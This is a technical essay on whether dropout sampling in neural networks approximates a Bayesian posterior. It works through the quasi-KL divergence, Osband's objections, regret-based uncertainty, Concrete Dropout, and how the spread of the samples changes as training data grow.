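Ghahramani co-wrote both this critique and the paper that proposed dropout sampling. Hron and colleagues found gaps in two earlier ways of avoiding the singularity. Gal and Ghahramani used narrow Gaussians, and Gal's thesis used a prior over the numbers a computer can represent. The derivation with narrow Gaussians assumes that a unit's weight vector gets longer as the layer gets wider, but engineers usually scale the starting weights to prevent that. The derivation in the thesis needs a "continuous relaxation" so that gradients exist, but Gal doesn't specify one. Defining it as whichever relaxation gives the dropout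 loss would be circular.

They repaired both arguments with a limit. As the Gaussians get narrower, or the grid of allowed numbers gets finer, the divergence grows without bound. The part that grows does not depend on q or on the prior, so one can subtract it. What remains is the same in both cases:

$$\mathrm{QKL}(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_{w} q(w)\,\log\frac{q(w)}{p(w)},$$

where the sum runs over the point masses, q(w) is the probability of a point and p(w) is the height of the prior's density there. They call it the quasi-KL divergence. Its gradients with respect to the learned weights match those of the dropout penalty, so existing dropout training already minimises it, together with the error on the data.

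If p is the posterior instead of the prior, a low quasi-KL requires the points to lie where the posterior density is high and their probabilities to be proportional to that density. Hron and colleagues checked that minimising the quasi-KL gives sensible answers in a simpler case, where they approximated an ordinary Gaussian with one confined to a line or plane. The best approximation lay along the directions in which the original Gaussian varied most. Principal component analysis, a standard method for summarising data in fewer dimensions, picks the same directions.

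The quasi-KL is not a true divergence, because it compares a probability with a density and can be negative. For example, it is about −2.07 nats for a single weight of 0.01 with a dropout rate of 0.5 and a prior standard deviation of 0.1. Shrinking the weight and the prior standard deviation towards zero together lowers it without limit. Anyone who chooses the prior's length-scale by minimising the quasi-KL may therefore end up with a network unaffected by its data. Hron and colleagues think this may be why users have to search for such settings on held-out data. They leave open whether minimising the quasi-KL gives a sensible approximation of the posterior, which is the claim the Bayesian interpretation most depends on.

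In the same paper, Hron and colleagues found a more serious problem with Gaussian dropout, a variant that multiplies each unit by random noise instead of switching it off. Its usual prior has infinite total probability, and with common networks the posterior does too, so there is no valid posterior to approximate. Cutting off the prior's extremes doesn't help, because the result can depend on how the cut-offs are widened. In a model with one weight and one observation, the posterior mean can approach zero, any positive number or infinity. Gaussian dropout still works well in practice, and Hron and colleagues give a non-Bayesian explanation. They argue that its objective balances fit to the data against a penalty that favours small weights and large noise, which can be a good way to train a network. Ordinary dropout avoids this particular problem because its Gaussian prior has finite total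 probability.

### What Gal's alternative priors repair

Gal had already recognised in the thesis chapter *Deep Insights* that using the bound to choose the length-scale, with narrow Gaussians, can make the model ignore the data. The prior over numbers a computer can represent keeps the KL divergence finite only because those numbers have limited precision, and a finer grid makes the divergence larger.

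A finite divergence can still be large. Suppose someone measures a quantity 99 times with a noise variance of 1, the measurements average 2, and the prior is a standard bell curve. The exact posterior is a bell curve centred on 1.98 with a standard deviation of 0.1. Gal's solution for dropout in linear regression also gives a learned weight of 1.98. At a dropout rate of 0.5, the approximation therefore puts half its probability at 1.98 and the other half at zero, almost 20 posterior standard deviations from the exact posterior's centre.

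On a grid with a spacing of one millionth, the KL divergence from this approximation to the posterior is about 110 nats. About 12 of them arise because two points cannot cover a bell curve that spans hundreds of thousands of grid points, and a grid ten times finer would add 2.3 nats to this part. The other 98 come from the probability that the approximation places at zero. The discrete prior makes the total finite but does not reduce those 98 nats. Real networks usually have many units with overlapping functions, so losing one does much less harm than in this example.

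Another weakness is that Gal had chosen the form of q to reproduce dropout. The spike-and-slab prior, a spike at zero plus a wide Gaussian, addresses this. With this prior, the best approximation for one unit's weights is the prior multiplied by a factor that depends on the data. That factor is intractable in a deep network, so Gal replaces it with a Gaussian around a learned value m. The product still has a spike at zero, and the probability of the spike now depends on m.

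Suppose a single weight has a prior probability of 0.5 of being zero, the wide Gaussian has a standard deviation of 1, and the Gaussian that stands in for the data has mean m and a standard deviation of 0.5. The posterior probability that the weight is zero is then 69% if m is 0, 31% if m is 1 and only 0.4% if m is 2. A posterior should behave this way, because data that support a large weight should rule out zero. Ordinary dropout would switch off the weight at the same rate in all three cases.

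Making the data Gaussian ever narrower doesn't lead to a fixed dropout rate either. By the formula in *Deep Insights*, the dropout probability, which is the probability of the spike, tends towards 1 only if m is exactly zero. For any other m it tends towards 0, though the chapter gives the limit as 1. Gal describes dropout as a proxy for the spike-and-slab scheme and suggests that searching over dropout rates imitates the scheme's dependence on the data to some extent. The scheme itself was hard to run because a term in the formula shrinks to zero too quickly for stable computation, and Gal left it for later research.

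In the derivation, Gal describes dropout as a crude treatment of a model with a sparsity prior, as Le Folgoc and colleagues do. They differ on how much is lost when the data cannot change each unit's chance of being dropped.

Learning the dropout rate is a partial remedy. In *Concrete Dropout*, Gal, Hron and Kendall acknowledge that well-calibrated uncertainty requires a search over dropout rates, which takes too much computation for large models and is impossible in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by acting. Their method replaces the on-or-off switches with values between 0 and 1, mostly near 0 or 1, so that ordinary gradient training can adjust the rate. Engineers no longer have to pick the rate, which answers part of Osband's objection, but the possible weights still lie close to the learned point and its projections. Osband and colleagues grant that the change improves the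 approximation as data accumulate, but note that nothing guarantees how fast it improves or how large its error is relative to exact Bayesian inference.

The tutorial *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (2023) makes two more practical complaints before mentioning the argument that dropout sampling is not Bayesian. The first is that the uncertainty is unstable. In the tutorial's own tests, it varied with the dropout rate, the length of training and the size of the network. The second is that users cannot specify a prior to include what they already know. This seems slightly too strong, because Gal's derivation lets the user set a length-scale and a noise level, though someone who leaves dropout on in an existing network may not have chosen either deliberately.

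### Whether a poor posterior means poor predictions

A network's predictions depend on its outputs, and very different distributions over the weights can give almost the same outputs. In a layer of 1,000 equal units with a dropout rate of 0.5, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ patterns of units on and off, and the sum of the units' contributions follows a bell curve so closely that nobody could tell from the outputs that the weights came from a finite set. The zero probability of the true model therefore has little effect on predictions, much less than the width of the bell curve. Osband's formula fixes that width at about 3% of the mean in this case.

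There is also evidence that dropout sampling predicts well by the usual scores. *On the Importance of Strong Baselines* (2018) re-examined four methods previously compared with dropout on the standard regression datasets. Those comparisons had used different experimental settings for the new method and for dropout. Under the same settings, dropout sampling beat several of these more orthodox Bayesian methods and came a close second to another. So even if dropout sampling gives a bad posterior, it can still predict well.

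But these scores are only weak evidence about the spread. On the Boston housing data, a network with no spread had nearly matched probabilistic backpropagation.

The spread matters more when a system acts on individual samples. In Thompson sampling, a common way to balance exploring against using what is already known, the system draws one plausible model and takes the action that looks best under it. Osband and colleagues consider a choice between two slot machines, one of which pays out slightly more often. With an accurate posterior, the samples converge as results accumulate, and the system rarely picks the worse machine. Suppose the system instead uses dropout at a rate of 0.5, with ten units for each machine. On average, one draw in 1,024 switches off all the units for the better machine, and the system then picks the worse one at least half the time. These mistakes are as frequent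 after a million plays as after a hundred. The true error rate is probably higher, since this calculation counts only the draws that switch off all ten units.

Osband and colleagues also tried dropout sampling on a grid where only one sequence of moves earns a reward and all others earn nothing or lose a little. It failed on large grids even after they tuned the dropout rate, and the best setting switched off 90% of the units at every step. The failure is not specific to dropout, because bootstrapped ensembles (sets of networks trained on different resamplings of the data) also failed on large grids unless each network had a fixed random function added to its output.

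Picking out doubtful cases for a person to check is less demanding than exploring a grid, because the spread only has to rank the cases. If it were ten times too large at every input, the ranking would be the same.

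## The case for judging the spread by the decision it supports

One can describe what dropout sampling computes without Bayesian statistics. The thinned networks form an ensemble, and the spread is the disagreement among its members. People who take this view consider the posterior irrelevant and judge the spread by whether it helps somebody make a stated decision well.

### Thinned networks as an ensemble

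The ensemble interpretation of dropout is older than the Bayesian one. Hinton and Srivastava presented dropout as a way to average a huge number of networks with little computation. They pointed out that dropout at a rate of 0.5 gives every thinned network equal weight, unlike Bayesian averaging. They also compared dropout to bagging, in which separate models learn from different random selections of the training cases. Dropout is an extreme form of this, because each model learns from a single case and shares its weights with all the others. Srivastava and colleagues called the posterior-weighted average the "Bayesian gold standard" and hoped to approach its performance with much less computation.

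For some networks, averaging provably helps. In a network with one hidden layer and a softmax output, the single pass with rescaled weights gives exactly the geometric mean of the thinned networks' probabilities, rescaled to add up to one. With two classes, if two thinned networks give the first class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, the single pass gives it 0.75, while the ordinary average used in dropout sampling is 0.7. Unless the thinned networks all agree, the single pass also gives the correct answer a higher log-probability than the thinned networks do on average. This holds whether or not the weights are related to a posterior. But it concerns only the average, and neither of the two original dropout papers used the disagreement among the thinned networks.

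In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) shared Osband's doubts about the Bayesian interpretation of dropout when nobody tunes the dropout rate on the training data. They found it more plausible in that case to interpret dropout as an ensemble, which led them to try estimating uncertainty with deep ensembles. They admitted that it is not obvious when or why an ensemble should give good uncertainty estimates, so they judged theirs by testing whether the predicted probabilities matched how often things happened, and whether uncertainty rose on data from a different source.

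Calling the thinned networks an ensemble does not improve their spread, which in Osband's example still depends on whether temperatures are recorded in Celsius or kelvin. Treating them as an ensemble only removes the requirement that the passes resemble a posterior, so we need another standard for judging the spread.

### Uncertainty as an expected loss

In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues take that standard from decision theory. Somebody has to choose an action a without knowing a fact z, and a loss ℓ(a, z) measures how bad the result is. Given some beliefs about z, the best action is the one with the lowest expected loss. The uncertainty is the loss that the person still expects from that action:

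$$h = \min_a \; \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\ell(a, z)\big],$$

where the average runs over the person's beliefs about z. If the action is to guess a number and the loss is the squared error, h is the variance. If the action is to state probabilities and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, h is the entropy. Anyone who has specified the loss has therefore already settled how to measure uncertainty.

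Other losses give less familiar measures. Suppose a doctor must decide whether to treat a patient, with a loss of 10 for missing the disease and 1 for needless treatment. If the doctor makes the better choice, the expected loss is greatest when the probability of disease is about 9%, where treating and not treating both have an expected loss of about 0.9. At 50%, the better choice is to treat, and the expected loss is only 0.5, although entropy is higher than at 9%.

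The beliefs can come from any procedure that turns data into predictions, including non-Bayesian ensembles, so dropout sampling qualifies. The reducible part of the uncertainty is how much h should fall after learning from more data collected in a specified way. This definition handles Young's hidden coin, because the reducible part depends on whether the new data include any examples of type B.

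Bickford Smith and colleagues also have evidence that an inaccurate estimate can be useful. In active learning, a system chooses which examples people should label next. In the cases they studied, the entropy of the prediction was a better estimate of how much uncertainty unlimited data would remove than mutual information was. Yet choosing examples by mutual information produced more accurate models. They suggest that mutual information tracks how much the next label would reveal about the model's parameters, which matters more when the system will get only a few labels. They do not claim that this holds everywhere, but it shows why the third camp wants to know what decision an estimate will support before judging it.

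They acknowledge two weaknesses in the definition. It can be hard to know what the loss should be, and h depends on the model's own beliefs, so a network that is confidently wrong gets a low score. They conclude that uncertainty alone does not show whether a model deserves trust, and that somebody has to check the model against outside data. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) builds this check into the definition of risk, with a separate bias term for the mismatch with the outside reference.

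### Regret

Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, apply the outside check to each input separately. Call the expected loss of the model's prediction at input x the risk, T\*(x). Even the best possible predictor, which knows the true probability of every label, has some expected loss, A\*(x). The difference is the regret:

$$E^*(x) = T^*(x) - A^*(x)$$

A\* is the true aleatoric uncertainty, and E\* is the true epistemic uncertainty. For squared error, the regret is the squared distance between the model's prediction and the true average. For log loss, it is the KL divergence from the model's probabilities to the true ones. If the task is only to name the most likely class, the regret is zero whenever the model names it correctly. For example, if an image is a cat with probability 0.9 and the model gives 0.55, the regret is 0.29 nats under log loss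 but zero for naming the class, because the model still picks "cat".

We can treat the spread as an estimate of a definite quantity, regret. For an exact Bayesian model, regret averaged over the posterior equals the mutual information under log loss and the variance of the predictions under squared error.

The same algebra works for any set of passes. In the earlier example with passes of 0.9 and 0.1, the averaged prediction is 0.5. The regret of predicting 0.5 would be 0.368 nats whether the truth were 0.9 or 0.1, which equals the mutual information. So the spread from dropout sampling is exactly the regret to expect if the truth were one of the thinned networks, picked at random. This suggests that Bayesian status matters to some extent, because the spread gives the size of the regret only if the passes are plausible candidates for the truth. Ranking inputs requires much less.

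Regret also differs from epistemic uncertainty, which is usually defined as the uncertainty that more data would remove. Regret includes errors that occur because a network is too simple for its task or badly trained, and more data may not fix those errors.

### Four tasks with different ideal scores

Researchers usually test an uncertainty score by using it for some task. Paplhám and colleagues worked out the ideal score for four common tasks, assuming that one knew everything about the data:

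| Task | Ideal score for an input | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Abstaining from risky predictions | Risk, T\* | The model's error, including noise |
| Spotting reducible error | Regret, E\* | The model's error beyond the noise |
| Detecting out-of-distribution inputs | Density of the input in the other source, divided by its density in the training source | The inputs only |
| Choosing which example to label next | Expected fall in the retrained model's risk over all inputs | The model after retraining |

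The ideal scores for the first two tasks lead to two kinds of gate. A gate is a rule that lets a system act when a score is below a threshold and makes it defer otherwise. Franc and Paplham (2025) illustrate the difference in *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction* with a straight line fitted to ten noisy points. Most inputs lie near zero, where the noise has a variance of 2.66, so a system that abstains whenever the expected squared error exceeds 2 refuses to answer where it has the most data. But the uncertainty about the line itself is only about a tenth of the noise there, so a gate based on regret lets the system answer.

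An out-of-distribution input comes from a different source than the training data. The best way to detect one is to compute the ratio of the input's probability density under the other source to its density under the training source. This ratio doesn't depend on the labels or the loss. As training data accumulate, a classifier's regret at an input can shrink to zero while the density ratio stays the same. The ratio also depends on what the other source is, so no single score can be ideal for every kind of unfamiliar input.

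The ideal score for choosing which inputs to label also includes how much each label would improve predictions on other inputs. An input can have a large regret and still be a poor choice if it is so unusual that labeling it would improve few other predictions. Computing the ideal score would require retraining the network for every candidate input and every possible label, so people use substitutes. One substitute, mutual information, is ideal if the aim is to learn as much as possible about a Bayesian model's parameters from a single label.

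To see how far the ideal scores differ, Paplhám and colleagues built a regression problem in which they knew every relevant quantity. One region had a rapidly oscillating curve and little noise, another had few training points, and a third had a lot of noise. For each score, they marked the 20% of inputs with the highest values. Of the inputs marked for either risk or regret, only 26% were marked for both. The overlap between risk and each of the remaining scores was at most 1%. When they measured real methods, the rankings also differed from task to task.

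Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, reach a similar conclusion by varying the loss used to define the uncertainty. For abstaining, they found that matching this loss to the task's loss worked best. For active learning, the best measure was a version of epistemic uncertainty that counts only disagreement about the most likely class. Passes of 0.9 and 0.6 have a mutual information of 0.063 nats, but this version gives zero because both passes favour the same class. For detecting out-of-distribution inputs, mutual information was the best of the measures they compared, which is consistent with the density ratio being ideal.

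### Limits on both risk and regret

A user may care about both risk and regret. Paplhám and colleagues consider a gated system that should act on as many inputs as possible, while its average risk and average regret on those inputs stay below fixed limits. The share of inputs on which it acts is its coverage. They prove that the best rule is to act when

$$(1-\lambda)\,A^*(x) + \lambda\,E^*(x) \le \tau, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2} \le \lambda \le 1,$$

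where the limits determine both the weight λ and the threshold τ.

The proof gives each limit a weight, measured in coverage. Let a be the weight on a unit of risk and b the weight on a unit of regret. The penalty for acting on an input is then aT\* + bE\*. Since T\* = A\* + E\*, this equals aA\* + (a + b)E\*, and the system should act if the total is below some fixed value. Dividing by 2a + b makes the weights on A\* and E\* add up to one and gives E\* the weight λ = (a + b)/(2a + b). If only the limit on risk matters, b is zero, λ is ½, and the rule ranks inputs by total risk. If only the limit on regret matters, λ is 1. λ never falls below ½ because regret is part of risk, so both limits apply to it.

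The theorem assumes that ties between inputs are negligible. Ties are common if the loss only counts wrong classes, because the regret is then zero wherever the model picks the right class. The best rule may then have to choose at random among tied inputs.

Paplhám and colleagues give an example with two images under log loss:

| Image | True chance of "cat" | Predicted chance | A\* | E\* | Risk |
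|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even cat-or-dog image | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Clear cat | 1 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

A system that ranks images by risk abstains on the even image first, while one that ranks them by regret abstains on the clear cat first. The order flips at a λ of about 0.54, so even a modest weight on regret changes it.

Which order is better depends on what happens after the system defers. Ranking by risk is right if deferring always incurs the same loss. If that loss is 0.65, for example, the system should defer on the even image, where acting incurs a loss of 0.69, and act on the cat. Ranking by regret is right if deferring means paying a fee to an expert who predicts as well as anyone could. With a fee of 0.3, deferring on the even image raises the total loss to 0.99, because the expert can't do better than the network. On the clear cat, the fee is still 0.3,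 but the expert reduces the loss by 0.60. Many systems that pass doubtful cases to a person seem closer to the second situation, though real experts make mistakes and may have information that the network lacks.

The theorem uses the true values of A\* and E\*, which a deployed network does not have. The two predictions have almost the same entropy, 0.693 and 0.688 nats, so the prediction alone hardly distinguishes the images. The spread may help, but it can also mislead. If every dropout pass gives the clear cat a probability of 0.55, the spread is zero and the regret is still 0.60. If half the passes give the even image a probability of 0.9 and the other half give it 0.1, the spread is 0.368 and the regret is zero. Because the thinned networks share weights, they can also share errors, which disagreement between them can't reveal.

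### The Bayesian reply

A defender of the Bayesian view can object that testing a score only on past decisions gives us no reason to trust it on new kinds of input. We would know that the score sorted the past cases well but not why, and the reason may not apply to the new inputs.

Suppose a network estimates house prices, and its spread is always a tenth of its estimate, much as in Osband's example. Errors in dollars tend to be larger for expensive houses, so the spread would rank past estimates by likely error quite well. The network then has to value houses in a poor district unlike any in its training data. Its estimates could be badly wrong, but the spread would be small because the estimates are low. The spread would have ranked past estimates well without measuring what the network had learned.

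A posterior would give a reason to expect better, since models that agree on the training data can disagree elsewhere. The theory of regret also relies partly on a posterior. Franc and Paplham prove that their gate, which uses the exact posterior, is optimal on average over a prior and the data it generates. Hofman and colleagues also assume a posterior is available when they define their measures. Anyone who uses these results to defend a score from dropout sampling has to explain why the thinned networks can replace the posterior.

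I think this objection is right about the limits of testing, but it supports dropout sampling less than it may seem to. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues point out that even exact Bayesian averaging is not guaranteed to cope with a change in the source of the data. Any guarantee depends on the prior and the model being right, and far from the data the uncertainty depends mostly on the prior. With tanh units, for instance, the uncertainty band in the carbon dioxide experiment stayed bounded however far the input was from the data. And if the critics are right that the thinned networks are a poor approximation to the posterior, the guarantee doesn't apply to dropout sampling anyway.

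Supporters of the decision view can also widen the test by holding back data from other hospitals, cities or cameras and checking whether the score still sorts those cases well. This tests only the changes somebody thought to include. For other changes, both sides need some reason to expect the spread to shrink with relevant data and grow where data are missing.

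## Whether the spread shrinks as data accumulate

If the spread measures what a network has not learned, it should fall as the training set gains relevant examples. In Bayesian theory, the variance of an exact posterior eventually falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of examples, so a hundred times as much data makes the standard deviation ten times smaller. Farquhar (2022) explains in *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* that this holds even for a model that cannot express the process behind the data. The posterior then narrows around the model's closest approximation to that process.

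Rosso, Rossi and colleagues caution in *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2025) that the guarantee does not hold for large networks, in which many different settings of the weights compute the same function. The 1/N rate is therefore only a rough guide for large models, though it is a firm standard for small ones.

### Copies of the same data

Osband and colleagues proved that the spread of dropout samples can fail to shrink at all as data accumulate. Their Lemma 1 shows that if the dropout rate and the penalty on the weights stay fixed, training a network on several copies of a dataset instead of one leaves the distribution of the dropout passes unchanged at every input. This holds for any network, loss and weight penalty.

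The proof is short. Training looks for the weights θ that minimise

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbb{E}_z\big[L(x_n,y_n;\theta,z)\big]+R(\theta),$$

where z is the random mask, L is the loss on one example and R is the penalty. Now replace the dataset with K copies of itself. The sum becomes K times larger, but so does the number of examples that divides it, and R does not involve the data. The expression therefore has the same value as before for every θ, and the same weights minimise it. At test time the masks come from the same distribution and act on the same weights, so the passes give the same outputs with the same probabilities.

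Osband and colleagues call the lemma "somewhat contrived", but it also applies to new data that look exactly like copies. Suppose ten tosses of a coin give 6 heads, and 1,000 tosses give 600. Apart from the order, the longer list is 100 copies of the shorter one. Actual copies would add no information, so they should not reduce the spread. But these tosses are all independent, so the standard error of the estimated chance of heads falls from 0.155 to 0.0155. A dropout network trained to estimate that chance would have the same spread in both cases.

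The lemma doesn't cover new examples that differ from the old ones, and it describes the best possible weights, which a real training run only approaches.

### The reply from weight decay

In *Deep Insights*, as in the original variational derivation, the weight decay is inversely proportional to N, so anyone who doubles the data should also halve the weight decay. Lemma 1 assumes that the weight decay stays the same, so it doesn't apply to someone who follows the derivation.

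Under the derivation, doubling the data without changing the weight decay means assuming twice the noise variance. Twice as many measurements with twice the variance carry no more information than before, so if the added data are copies of the original, even the exact posterior of that model would not change. A defender of dropout sampling can therefore fairly attribute the lemma's result to a mistake in the settings.

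We can test this reply on a model with one weight. The data are N measurements of the same quantity, with a noise variance of 1 and an average of 2. The input is always 1, so the network's output equals its weight. The prior on the weight is a standard normal distribution. With dropout, the output is a learned number m with probability 1 − p and zero otherwise.

When the weight is off, the error is the same whatever m is, so m matters only on the passes where the weight is on. For those passes, with the correct penalty, training minimises

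$$N(2-m)^2+m^2,$$

which gives m = 2N/(N + 1). The standard deviation of the passes, which serves as the spread here, is m√(p(1 − p)). At a dropout rate of 0.1, that is 0.3 times the weight.

| Measurements | Learned weight | Dropout spread | Exact posterior's standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.300 | 0.707 |
| 10 | 1.818 | 0.545 | 0.302 |
| 100 | 1.980 | 0.594 | 0.100 |
| 1,000 | 1.998 | 0.599 | 0.032 |

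Setting the weight decay correctly makes the spread grow as data accumulate, when it should shrink. With little data, the penalty keeps the weight close to zero. As N grows, the penalty matters less, so the weight rises towards 2 and the spread increases. If the engineer had kept the penalty at the strength used for ten measurements, the spread would have stayed at 0.545.

The spread in this model is proportional to the size of the weight. If the measurements averaged 20 instead of 2, the spread would be ten times larger, but the width of the exact posterior would not change. If they averaged zero, the weight and the spread would both be zero, even with only one measurement.

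### Many units for the same job

In real networks, many units can do the same job. Gal had argued that training determines how much of the injected noise reaches the output, and a small extension of the model shows one way this can happen. The extended network has d inputs that all equal 1. Each input has its own switch and its own weight with a standard normal prior, and the output is the sum of the weights whose switches are on.

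For any set of passes, the average squared error equals the squared error of their average plus their variance. Dropout training minimises the average squared error, so it does push the variance down. Here it does so by dividing the total equally among the copies, so that losing one of them hardly matters. Each weight becomes

$$m=\frac{2N}{N\big(1+(1-p)(d-1)\big)+1}.$$

At a dropout rate of 0.1, the spread of the sum is then:

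| Copies of the input | Spread after 10 measurements | Spread after 1,000 measurements |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.545 | 0.599 |
| 10 | 0.206 | 0.208 |
| 100 | 0.067 | 0.067 |
| 1,000 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| Exact posterior, any number of copies | 0.30 to 0.32 | 0.032 |

Once there are several copies, using 100 times as many makes the dropout spread about ten times smaller, whereas 100 times as much data changes it by at most 10%. The spread of the exact posterior shrinks with more data and changes little, if at all, with more copies. The two spreads match only by coincidence, at about 4 copies for 10 measurements and about 444 copies for 1,000.

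Training penalizes variance, but the penalty doesn't gain relative weight as data accumulate. Each new example adds a squared error for the average prediction and a variance term, so the balance between them stays the same. The spread could shrink in a real network if more data led training to distribute the same function across more units, but nothing makes the number of such units grow in proportion to N.

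*On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty* (Fellaji, Pennerath and colleagues, 2024) argues that a larger network should show more epistemic uncertainty on the same data, since it leaves more functions possible. The paper tests this with a fixed dropout rate of 0.3, enlarging a network's two hidden layers in steps from 128 and 64 units to 2,048 and 1,024. On two of three image datasets, no step raised the average mutual information. On the third, about 12% of the steps did. The effect of redundancy may help to explain this result, but it can't be the whole explanation, because deep ensembles, which don't sample masks, mostly showed the same pattern.

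### Letting the data set the dropout rate

So far the dropout rate has been fixed. Gal holds that the rate is part of the approximating distribution, so it should change with the data. *Deep Insights* works this out for linear regression, where every step has an exact formula except the KL term, which is approximated in the usual way.

The variational objective improves with the entropy of the dropout switches, H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p), which is highest when the dropout rate p is 0.5. Errors on the data push the best rate lower, because dropping useful inputs makes predictions worse. The total error grows with the number of examples, N, but the entropy term doesn't. Gal divides the objective by N and shows that the best dropout rate goes to zero as N goes to infinity. The approximate posterior then collapses to a single point, as the exact posterior does.

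This is a real answer to the charge that dropout noise can never go away. It describes only the limit, though, and the speed matters too. Gal does not apply the objective to the one-weight model, but doing so takes only a few lines. With m at its best value, the terms that depend on the dropout rate are

$$p\,\frac{N^2\bar y^2}{N+1}-2H(p),$$

where ȳ is the average measurement. The fraction is the extra loss from dropping the weight. Setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives

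$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\exp\!\left(-\frac{N^2\bar y^2}{2(N+1)}\right).$$

For ten measurements that average 2, the exponent is −18.2 and the best dropout rate is about 0.000000013. With this tuned rate, the spread is about 0.0002, which is about 1,500 times smaller than the exact posterior's standard deviation of 0.302. With a fixed rate, the spread was almost twice as large as it should be.

The formula also shows why. The exact posterior is a bell curve centred on Nȳ/(N + 1) with variance 1/(N + 1), and the right-hand side of the equation equals its height at zero divided by its height at the peak. The tuned rate therefore reflects how plausible it is that the weight is zero. After ten measurements, zero lies six standard deviations from the peak, so the rate is tiny. The rate doesn't measure whether the weight might be 1.6 instead of 1.8, because dropout can't place any probability at 1.6 while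 the learned weight is 1.8.

Redundancy changes the result again. Take 100 copies of the input, with one dropout rate for all of them, and minimise the same objective:

| Measurements | Best dropout rate | Dropout spread | Exact posterior's standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.197 | 0.316 |
| 1,000 | 0.38 | 0.154 | 0.032 |
| 50,000 | 0.00005 | 0.0013 | 0.0045 |

If 100 weights do the same job, switching off one of them does little harm, so the data do little to stop the entropy term from pushing the dropout rate towards 0.5. The rate drops sharply only when the number of measurements becomes comparable to the square of the number of duplicate weights. The spread shrinks as data accumulate and eventually goes to zero, but on the way it is too small, then about five times too large, then too small again.

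### Concrete Dropout

Concrete Dropout, which learns the dropout rate during training, applies this objective to deep networks. Gal and colleagues call a fixed rate a "degeneracy" when the goal is to represent uncertainty. They reason, much as in the one-weight example, that a network with a fixed rate can reduce its epistemic uncertainty only by shrinking its weights. It can eliminate that uncertainty only by setting the weights to zero, and then it would no longer fit the data.

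"Concrete Dropout" tested its method on artificial data from the line y = 2x + 8, with added noise of standard deviation 1. The training sets ranged from 10 to 10,000 points, and the networks had three hidden layers of 1,024 units. The spread fell as the data grew, and the separate estimate of the noise approached its true value of 1. The learned dropout rates were close to 0.5 in every layer on the smallest training set, and were still between 0.2 and 0.4 on the largest.

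That is far from zero for a straight line and 10,000 points. A thousand times more data should make the standard deviation of an exact posterior about 32 times smaller. In Osband's formula, the ratio of the spread to the average depends on p/(1 − p), so lowering the rate from 0.5 to 0.2 only halves the spread. Any larger fall must come from changes in the weights. Rates that stay this high are consistent with the calculation with 100 copies, since a layer of 1,024 units has far more capacity than a straight line needs. Gal and colleagues also point out that the entropy term grows with the size of the layer, which keeps the rates in large networks closer to 0.5.

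The dropout rates also fell unevenly across layers. Gal and colleagues trained a network with three hidden layers of 512 units on handwritten digits. As the training set grew, the rates of the first two layers went to zero, while those of the last hidden layer and the output layer changed comparatively little. Gal and colleagues interpret this as growing confidence about how to transform the input. On a set of standard regression problems, the rate at the input layer always fell to nearly zero.

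Concrete Dropout removes the most serious form of Osband's objection, because more data change the dropout rate, even if the new data are copies of the old. But the size of the change depends on how many units the engineer gave the network, which has little to do with the evidence.

### What happens in practice with a fixed rate

Most people who use dropout sampling don't learn the dropout rate. Experiments often find that the spread they get still shrinks as data accumulate, although one might conclude from Lemma 1 and the one-weight model that it never does.

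Kendall and Gal kept the dropout rate and the weight decay fixed in their depth experiment, and the epistemic variance still fell as the training set grew. It also fell in a second task, labelling every pixel of a street scene as road, car, pedestrian and so on. The variance of the raw class scores was 0.00196 with a quarter of the images, 0.00166 with half and 0.00136 with all.

These results are consistent with the lemma because the added images were new. New images change the errors that training minimises, which changes the best weights, and the spread depends on the weights. The networks were also still improving, with the mean squared error in the depth task falling by a factor of 2.2 over the same range. The lemma implies that if Kendall and Gal had instead used four copies of the smallest training set with the same settings, the best weights would have given the same spread as those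 for a single copy.

The amount of shrinkage is harder to reconcile with a posterior. At the 1/N rate, four times as many images would divide the variance by four, but it fell by a factor of 2.8 in the depth task and only 1.4 in the street scenes. The variance on unrelated indoor photographs behaved more oddly. Training on the whole depth dataset instead of a quarter of it cut that variance from 15.0 to 4.87, a larger factor than on familiar images, while the same change with the street scenes raised it slightly, from 0.0109 to 0.0118. The drop isn't necessarily wrong, because a network may learn something about indoor depth from outdoor images. But Kendall and Gal don't report errors on the indoor photographs, so it's unclear whether the networks improved there.

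Osband and colleagues found no such shrinkage in a simpler setting. They fitted a curve with one input, with a network of two hidden layers of 20 units each, and plotted the dropout band as the amount of data grew. The band did not converge, while the band from networks trained on resampled data behaved much more reasonably. They conclude that the failure to narrow "extends to any neural network architecture".

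That seems too strong given the vision results. The two can plausibly be reconciled if the spread changes while new data are still changing what the network has learned, and then settles. An exact posterior would keep narrowing after that point, because each further example that agrees with the current estimate makes the alternatives less likely.

Rosso and colleagues made the broadest study of the question. They trained several kinds of network on subsets of standard datasets, mostly of images, and measured the average mutual information on a fixed test set. In most cases it followed a power law, roughly proportional to N raised to a constant power. The 1/N rate corresponds to a power of −1. For one family of image classifiers, they used dropout rates of 0.2 and 0.5 and averaged over ten subsets and starting points, so the pattern is unlikely to be an accident of one training run.

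Rosso and colleagues could not predict the powers, however, which they say "vary unpredictably with design choices". Changing the training method could even reverse the direction. With a dropout rate of 0.5 and sharpness-aware minimisation, which searches for weights that can change slightly without raising the loss much, the mutual information rose as the training set grew. They hypothesise that this method steers training towards regions with more varied functions.

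A small language model was trained, with a dropout rate of 0.1, to add whole numbers and give the remainder after division by 97. Its uncertainty followed clear power laws only after very long training, and rose slightly on the largest training set.

The 1/N guarantee doesn't cover these networks, so a power other than −1 isn't necessarily a failure. Rosso and colleagues also found varying powers for deep ensembles and for other approximations to the posterior. The reversal is more damaging, because changing the training method adds no new evidence about the world.

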